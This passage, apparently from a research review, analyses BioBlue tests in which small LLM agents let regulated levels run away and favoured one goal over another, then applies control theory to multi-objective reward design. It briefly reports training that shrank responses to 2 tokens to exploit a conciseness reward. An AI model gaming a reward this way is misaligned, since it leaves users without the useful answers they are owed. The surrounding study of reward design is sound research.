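|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a food supply that regrows, without large variations | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, often in repeating cycles; Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much |
| One setpoint | Hold one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two setpoints | Hold two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far above its target |
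| Two unbounded goals | Divide up to 10 units a step between two goals, each with diminishing returns | Both models tended to maximise one goal and neglect the other |

In the tasks with setpoints, each level has a target of 100, with a band around it in which errors carry no penalty. Outside the band, the reward falls whether the level is too high or too low. The agent chooses how much to consume, and each level then changes as follows:

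new level = old level + consumption + random change

Consumption can't be negative, so when a level is too high the agent has to wait for random losses to bring it down. Each level has its own resource and neither affects the other, so there is no coupling. The agent would do well with the simple rule of consuming the shortfall, or nothing if there is none.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate types of failure rather than rank models. They describe failures as rare with one setpoint and systematic with two. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some runs succeeded to the end, but that agents usually didn't recover once they began to fail. The published excerpts come only from failed runs, so they can't show how common failure was.

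### One failed run

In one run with two setpoints, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps. The second level then rose:

| Step | Second level before, relative to target | Amount consumed | Random change | Second level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| 39 | +3 | 3 | −5 | +1 |
| 40 | +1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 41 | −1 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 42 | +1 | 4 | +3 | +8 |
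| 47 | +14 | 5 | +1 | +20 |
| 51 | +27 | 8 | +2 | +37 |
| 92 | +210 | 9 | −7 | +212 |
| 100 | +228 | 3 | −4 | +227 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose date the failure to step 42, but it seems to have begun earlier. At steps 38 to 40, the agent consumed 2 or 3 units each time even though the level was already slightly above target. Over steps 38 to 41 it consumed 10 units while random losses removed 10, so the level ended where it had started. These losses hid the overconsumption until a random gain at step 42.

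Meanwhile, the agent kept regulating the first level. Before each of the last three steps, that level was 1, 6 and 3 units short, and the agent consumed 1, 5 and 6 units of its resource, respectively.

### Why this is not oscillation or fighting

The agent kept adding to the level, whereas an oscillating loop would have pushed it back down. A single agent made both choices and no opposing action pushed the second level down, so controllers were not working against each other either.

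The failure looks more like a thermostat wired backwards. If such a thermostat controls a heater with adjustable output, its push grows in proportion to the error, and the error grows exponentially. GPT-4o mini behaved differently in another run, where the second level ended 10,978 units above its target. It consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and reached 325 by step 99. Each portion was 5 units larger than the last, apart from a few steps when it consumed only the first resource. The portion grew about 16-fold, from 20 to 315 units, while the error grew 32-fold, from 309 to 10,027, so the agent seems to have been continuing its own sequence of numbers instead of responding to the level.

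The cycles in the sustainability task point to the same conclusion. In one run, GPT-4o mini's harvests settled into a repeating cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units. Feedback could not have caused the oscillation during the last seven steps, because the measured food supply stayed at 20 units throughout them.

### Competing explanations

The best-supported explanation is that agents imitate their past actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models imitate their own earlier replies more strongly when the history is longer, even in identical situations. With the full history, GPT-4o mini averaged 64.6 points across eight tasks. Periodically cutting the history back to the latest exchange raised the average to 71.1 but lowered the score on two tasks.

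Telling a model about its mistake may not stop it from repeating the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models a choice of four actions, one of which had just failed. Recording the failed action and its error message raised the probability of repeating that action from 0.06 to 0.54. The action's text accounted for 83% of the effect, and an instruction not to repeat the action didn't help. BioBlue's history also keeps each excessive portion beside the report of the damage. But Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in BioBlue's models.

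Imitation can also make an agent look like a maximiser when it isn't one. Because consumption can't be negative, an agent that habitually consumes a fixed amount greater than the average random loss drives the level upwards. Near the end of the first run, GPT-4o mini's portions fell one unit at a time from 10 to 3 while the level stayed more than 200 units too high. A maximiser would have kept consuming as much as it could, and a working regulator would have stopped at once.

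Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may nevertheless give models a tendency to maximise. If developers add rewards together, 10 units of one good can be worth as much as 5 units each of two goods, so the total doesn't favour balance. This could explain why agents neglected one of the two unbounded goals. BioBlue doesn't test the idea, because both models were already trained.

It is harder to explain why the models coped with one setpoint but not with two. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours imitation but leaves this question open. In the run that ended at 10,978, the agent consumed exactly one resource in every published step after the seventh. It chose the first resource when the first level was too low, and otherwise the second, however high the second level was. An agent with a habit of always consuming something would do this, and with only one setpoint it would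 have no other resource to turn to. But such a habit can't be the whole explanation, because in another run the agent twice consumed nothing, then began adding 5 units of the second resource at almost every step, although that level was already about 30 units too high.

The prompt's wording may encourage such a habit. It includes an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" and allows a reply of zero, but contains no explanation that waiting is sometimes the right action. In the task with unbounded goals, the researchers added a sentence saying that balance is beneficial. Performance improved, but failures still occurred. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began by giving 5 units to each goal, then shifted one unit from the first goal to the second at every step, so that the second goal received all 10 from step 6 onwards.

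A full context window is an unlikely cause, because the failures began long before the window filled. The latest report also contained everything the agent needed to choose well, and the agent in the first run was still using it to regulate the first level. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a similar result from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, where failures were not clearly connected to when the window filled. But a model can lose track of its instructions before the window fills. Wan and colleagues found that, as the history grows, models pay more attention to their own replies and less to the original instructions.

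The random disturbances can't explain the large errors, because in the published excerpts they range from −7 to +5 and often lower the level. They can hide the start of a failure, as they did before step 42, and they make averages over several runs harder to interpret. Pihlakas and colleagues list other problems with such averages: failures begin at different steps, successful runs dilute them, and the average looks balanced if one run inflates the first level and another the second.

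*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes experiments that could separate these explanations. One would show the agent only the current levels, without its past actions. If a runaway still began when the levels were near target, imitation of those actions couldn't be the cause. Other tests would change the length of the history, describe doing nothing in positive terms, or clear the context when an automatic detector flags a runaway.

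### Evidence from 2026

BioBlue's published results cover only two small models from 2024, so they can't show whether the far more capable models of late 2026 would fail in the same way. Repetition, the most likely cause, still occurs. *DeLoop* (October 2026) reports that agents get stuck in loops even when they receive summaries designed to preserve their past actions. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (October 2026) describes agents that repeat invalid actions after reinforcement learning, but its experiments mainly use smaller models. Neither study tests whether an agent can hold several quantities at target.

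Recent work on language models as controllers comes closer to that task. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) has models use a heater and a fan to hold a temperature at its setpoint. The prompt describes competing objectives, but the models regulate only one quantity. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, covers language models that control equipment directly. It describes their competence as real but uneven and finds no stability guarantees for them. It considers them suitable only rarely, for slow processes that tolerate delay.

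Passing BioBlue's test with two setpoints would not show that a model can handle coupling, because the two levels are independent. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) examines language models that tune the controllers of coupled processes. It warns that tuning each loop of such a process separately can be worse than no control.

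## Which decoupling methods carry over to reward design

Engineers deal with harmful coupling by changing which input controls which output, adding a decoupler, running loops at different speeds or dropping a target. A designer who trains one agent on several rewards can borrow some of these methods. But if the agent follows the gradient of a single fixed sum of those rewards in small enough steps, its training can't cycle, whereas separate control loops can.

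### Why a fixed sum does not cycle

Let R be the weighted sum of the rewards, and suppose that training moves the policy's parameters continuously along the gradient of R. R then rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it increases whenever the parameters are moving. The parameters therefore can't cycle, because a cycle would return R to an earlier value.

The response matrix leads to the same conclusion. It describes how changing each parameter alters the push training gives to every other parameter. Its entries are second derivatives of R, which don't depend on the order of differentiation, so the matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. The valves with couplings of 2 and −2, by contrast, oscillated because their eigenvalues were complex.

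*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) separates these two kinds of response for several learners, each with its own loss. In a potential game, the response is symmetric, and the learners follow the gradient of a single function. In a Hamiltonian game, any two learners affect each other equally but with opposite signs, and the learners move at right angles to a gradient. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) compares the orbits of learners in Hamiltonian games to those in classical mechanics, where total energy stays constant. A policy and its Lagrange multiplier interact as learners do in a Hamiltonian game.

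The argument applies only to training, so a trained shower agent can still overcorrect when the pipe delays the water. It also doesn't guarantee that every reward improves, since R can rise while one of its parts falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained three small language models to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, using ten ways of combining the rewards. In 19 of the 30 runs, one reward fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy.

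### How oscillation comes back

Real training updates parameters in discrete steps. If an objective is a squared error with a curvature of 1, a step of size s multiplies the error by 1 − s, so the error shrinks only if s is below 2. If N such objectives depend on the same combination of parameters, their curvatures add up and the factor becomes 1 − Ns, so s must be below 2/N. At s = 0.3, the error shrinks smoothly with one objective, overshoots zero but still shrinks with six, and grows with seven.

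The objectives don't have to disagree for this to happen. Seven that want exactly the same thing are as unstable as seven with different setpoints along the same line. These are the limits for several simple cases:

| Training on objectives with a curvature of 1 | Largest stable step |
|---|---|
| One objective | 2 |
| Sum of N objectives in the same direction | 2/N |
| Sum of N objectives in perpendicular directions | 2 |
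| Average of N objectives in the same direction | 2 |
| One objective, with gradients one update old | 1 |
| One objective, with gradients ten updates old | 0.15 |
| One objective, with momentum of 0.9 | 3.8, with overshoot above 0.003 |

Averaging the rewards restores the original limit, but it makes training N times slower on unrelated objectives. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for a method whose weights add up to 1, with a step no larger than 1 divided by the weighted sum of the objectives' curvature bounds. *Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (2025) finds that aligned objectives can speed up gradient descent if the weights suit them.

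Adapting the weights during training also removes the protection, because R is then no longer a fixed function. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) tested IMTL, which rescales each task's loss during training. Every IMTL run on a set of simulated robot tasks crashed with a numerical overflow. They suspect that unbounded scaling factors caused it.

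### Measuring the interaction

A designer can calculate relative gains from the gradients before choosing a remedy. Suppose two rewards have gradients of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9. A unit of weight on the first reward raises it at a rate of 1 if the second reward is free to change. If the second has to stay constant, training can use only the part of the first gradient perpendicular to the second, and the rate drops to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The relative gain is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, which is in the range where control engineers expect trouble.

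An overlap of −0.9 gives the same relative gain as an overlap of 0.9, about 5.3, because the relative gain measures how hard it is to move the rewards separately, whether they agree or conflict. It can also reveal problems that checking each pair would miss. For example, if one gradient overlaps by 0.7 with each of two perpendicular gradients, its relative gain is about 2 against either of them but 50 against both together.

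The perpendicular part of a gradient can't be longer than the whole gradient, so with exact gradients a reward's relative gain with its own weight is at least 1. Uhlmann and Wang (2026), in *Entrywise nonnegativity of the inverse relative gain array in dimension six*, study the arrays that come from such symmetric matrices. Each row still adds up to 1, so the other entry in the example's first row is −4.3. With two rewards, swapping which weight is paired with which reward never helps.

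A negative relative gain therefore requires a mismatch between what the designer trains on and what the designer measures. Suppose a reward model for helpfulness raises measured helpfulness by 1 and lowers measured safety by 2, while a reward model for safety raises measured safety by 1 and lowers measured helpfulness by 2. The relative gain is 1/(1 − 4) = −1/3. A controller that raises each weight whenever the matching measurement is too low would run away, like the valves with a = b = 2. This conclusion comes from the algebra and the analogy with the valves, not from an experiment.

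Lu and Jiang derive a test that needs only the rewards of sampled responses and no separate gradients. In a small idealized update, a reward rises if it has a positive covariance with the total score, meaning that responses with higher totals also tend to have higher values of that reward. For a weighted sum, this covariance is

Cov(rᵢ, total) = w₁ · Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + w₂ · Cov(rᵢ, r₂) + …

so the covariances between rewards do the same job as the overlaps between gradients.

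The test had mixed success. On an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness, which the researchers measured by word count, was negative for 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the instruction-following score rose by 0.19. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative for less than 1% of prompts. The rule predicts only the next update. Lu and Jiang also found interference where the gradients didn't strongly conflict, so a designer can't rely on gradient overlaps alone.

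### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying a reward by 10 makes its gradient ten times as long but doesn't change its direction. The relative gains stay the same, just as Bristol's array doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Normalizing each reward, as GDPO does for language models, therefore changes the rewards' weights but not their coupling.

Changing the weights can still produce an update that raises two rewards whose gradients conflict. If the gradients are not exactly opposed, scaling them to equal length and adding them is enough, at least for a small step. With more rewards, suitable weights exist whenever some direction improves all of them. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it calls methods that only scale the losses powerless for gradients more than 90 degrees apart. These methods can't remove the conflict,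 but with the right weights they can keep it from lowering either reward.

The difficulty is finding the weights. *AutoScale* (2025) compares many sets of fixed weights to learn why some do well, by measuring how much the gradients conflict and how much their lengths differ.

### Projecting out the conflict

Gradient projection is the closest counterpart to a decoupler in wide use. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced it under the name PCGrad, for networks that learn several tasks at once. The algorithm compares each task's gradient gᵢ with the others in random order. If gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

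gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) · gⱼ

It then adds up the adjusted gradients. Gradients that agree stay as they are, so PCGrad does nothing about an overlap of +0.9.

The easy and hard rewards from the language-model example had gradients of length 3 and 1 and an overlap of −1.5. With equal weights, the easy reward rose at a rate of 7.5 and the hard one fell at 0.5. After projection, the easy reward rises at 6.75 and the hard one at 0.75, which increases the total rate from 7 to 7.5.

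*MAdam* (2026) points out that the result of projection is still a weighted sum of the original gradients. In this example the weights are 1.17 for the easy reward and 2.5 for the hard one, so a designer who knew the gradients could make the same update by reweighting. If the two gradients have equal length, the weights are also equal, and projection only lengthens the step.

Because these weights depend on the current gradients, the updates no longer follow the gradient of a fixed function. This does little harm with two rewards, since the projected update never lowers their sum, but with three rewards it can. Suppose three gradients of length 1 have pairwise dot products of −0.6, −0.6 and −0.28. After PCGrad projects the first gradient away from the second and then from the third, the first conflicts with the second again. In a quarter of the possible projection orders, the combined update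 lowers the total reward. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes an alternative called CAGrad, notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks.

Even with two tasks, PCGrad can stop making progress too early. Yu and colleagues prove that for convex losses and small enough steps, it reaches either the lowest combined loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. They expect gradient noise to prevent the second outcome in practice.

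They also say that conflict causes trouble when one gradient is much longer than the other and the combined loss is strongly curved, but not on its own. Their second theorem gives conditions under which one projected update beats one plain update. These include a minimum step size, at which the plain update overshoots so far that it doesn't reduce the combined loss. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so projection may also help with smaller steps, but the theorem mainly describes a remedy for steps that are too long.

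In its first results on a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, PCGrad solved all ten tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another. A single network trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half the tasks in either set.

Later comparisons are much less favourable. Kurin and colleagues trained the plain sum with the usual single-task techniques, such as regularization, a larger store of past experience and better normalization of rewards, and found that no specialized method consistently beat it on the robot tasks or on three image benchmarks. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on an image benchmark with 40 tasks, and on the 50 robot tasks it took more than a week, compared with 15 hours. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) lists scores of 0.72 for PCGrad and 0.83 for CAGrad on the ten robot tasks.

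There is better evidence for a related method on language models. CAGrad starts from the weighted sum and turns the update towards the direction that most improves whichever objective is doing worst. Chen and colleagues found that this can overcorrect in favour of an objective the user gave little weight, so they limit each objective's share of the correction to its weight. On a summarization task where quality and brevity favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the examples, their method improved both objectives, while the weighted sum generally improved the more heavily weighted one at the other's expense.

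Their convergence theorem shows that the clipped method can converge only to points where the gradient of the plain weighted loss is also zero. Clipping changes the path taken during optimization and may lead to a better one of these points.

Lu and Jiang's results depend on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference, so the alternatives helped. On the slightly older Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak with a method that looks for a direction good for all objectives, compared with 0.14 with the plain sum. Developers continue to try to separate objectives at the gradient step, as in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026), which trains a language model on lists of product titles.

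Full inversion would go further than projection by letting each command move only one reward. For an overlap of 0.9, it would need weights of 5.3 and −4.7 to raise the first reward by one unit without changing the second. Skogestad and Morari warned against such inversion when relative gains are large, and reward designers have the same reason for caution because their gradients are noisy.

### Target bands and rewards that favour the worst-off target

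A target-band reward has no gradient inside the band, so it doesn't push the policy or conflict with other rewards there. An agent that is also maximizing another reward will usually push the regulated quantity to one edge of the band and hold it there. That edge then acts as the setpoint, so the designer has to place it where a small measurement error is harmless.

The conciseness reward in Lu and Jiang's experiments shows what can happen without a band. A response earned the reward if it was shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, so the standard tightened as responses got shorter. Training on conciseness alone cut the average length from 989 tokens to 2. In a summarization task with three rewards, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. A fixed length limit would stop rewarding further cuts once a response met it, although Lu and Jiang didn't test one for comparison.

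A concave reward has diminishing returns, so it does something similar without a sharp edge. In 2021, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, compared several such functions. The one they favoured transforms each reward x before adding them up:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

An agent that scores 2 on one objective and −2 on another gets 1.1 − 6.4 = −5.3, while an agent that scores 0 on both gets 0. A plain sum would rate them equally. A strict maximin rule would count only the worst objective, whereas this soft version gives some credit for the others.

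With concave rewards, the weight on each reward is the slope of f, which changes as the agent learns but depends only on that reward's own level. The total is still one fixed function, so training that follows its gradient in small steps can't cycle, which is an advantage over projection and multipliers. But the steps may have to be very small. At x = −3 the curvature of f is about 20, which cuts the largest stable step for one objective from 2 to 0.1.

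Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four small grid worlds, each with one performance reward and one safety reward, and multiplied one or the other by factors from 0.01 to 100. No function was clearly best, as all the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well and differed mainly in how many mistakes they made while learning. Reward scale mattered a great deal. In a box-pushing task, three of the five functions scored about 11 with the original rewards, but all five scored about −15 when the safety reward was a hundredth of its original size. The researchers applied the functions to estimated action values in Q-learning, so the results don't test the argument about gradients.

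Smith and colleagues also warn of decision paralysis. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of scoring below zero on any one objective, independently of the others. With two objectives, it avoids a negative score on both 81% of the time, but with 40 it avoids one on all of them only 1.5% of the time. Under a strict maximin rule, the agent would then almost always do nothing. They suggest that it could ask a human for guidance at that point.

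Lu and Jiang's comparison includes a soft rule of this kind, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which gives most weight to the objective furthest from its best value. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it reached a final accuracy of 0.44, one of the two highest, but its responses were three to four times as long as those of Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 0.42.

### Weights that change slowly

Running loops at different speeds helps only when the weights adapt, because a fixed weighted sum has only one loop. In the single-lag loop under integral control, the response does not overshoot when the integral gain is 0.25 or less, so the weight must adapt at least four times more slowly than the policy to avoid overshoot.

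When gradients overlap more, the weights have to change even more slowly relative to the policy. Two gradients with an overlap of 0.9 have a weak direction in which training moves at a tenth of the usual speed. In the model used for the robots' coupled multipliers, with a proportional gain of 1, the weights then have to change 40 times more slowly than the policy, instead of four times. The robot experiments that updated multipliers once every 200 policy updates are the closest test of such a difference in speed, but they didn't vary the overlap.

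Some methods don't make this separation. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) recalculates the weights at each step to minimize the average loss at the next step. In Lu and Jiang's tests, this method's accuracy fell 0.135 from its peak, about as much as the 0.141 drop with fixed weights.

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, keeps a moving average of each reward's covariance with the training signal and raises that reward's weight only while the average is below a target. It never lowers a weight, so no single weight can oscillate, though the ratio between two weights still can. With a high target for accuracy, accuracy's drop from its peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101 and its final value rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

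The covariance never reached that target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step until it made up 74% of the total. This is windup, and it may have produced some of the improvement simply by weighting accuracy more heavily. COVER also couldn't prevent the summaries from collapsing, probably because the collapse happened too fast for a slow controller.

### Fewer targets

*Module 6*, a course page from the University of Edinburgh, lists choosing different variables as one way to reduce interaction. This was the most effective remedy for both the valves and the distillation column, but it has no direct counterpart in reward design because all the gradients act on the same parameters. The closest equivalent is to use a separate network for each need, as in the simulated animals, but those networks still share one body.

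A designer can change the number of targets instead. O'Reilly's textbook section *13.10. Summary* advises engineers to reconsider how many loops they close when relative gains exceed 25. For two rewards, a relative gain of 25 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.98. No study has established such a threshold for rewards, so 0.98 is only a rough guide.

Lu and Jiang's experiments show how much a dropped target can be worth. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the end of training:

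| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone gave the best accuracy and most of the gain in clarity, and it halved the length without any reward for brevity. A designer who could accept a length of 505 tokens would do better to drop the clarity and brevity rewards.

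The reverse didn't work. Training on clarity alone raised accuracy to about 0.42 within the first 40 steps, but it then fell to 0.134. At any given moment, a small step along either reward's exact gradient changes the other reward by the same amount, but the gradients change as the model learns. Two rewards that look redundant early in training may stop improving together later, so a designer who drops one should keep measuring it.

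Merging two rewards into one has a similar drawback. The agent still learns to raise their sum, but nothing in training controls the difference between them. This is acceptable when the difference is mostly noise, but dangerous when the designer added the second reward to catch the rare cases where the two disagree.
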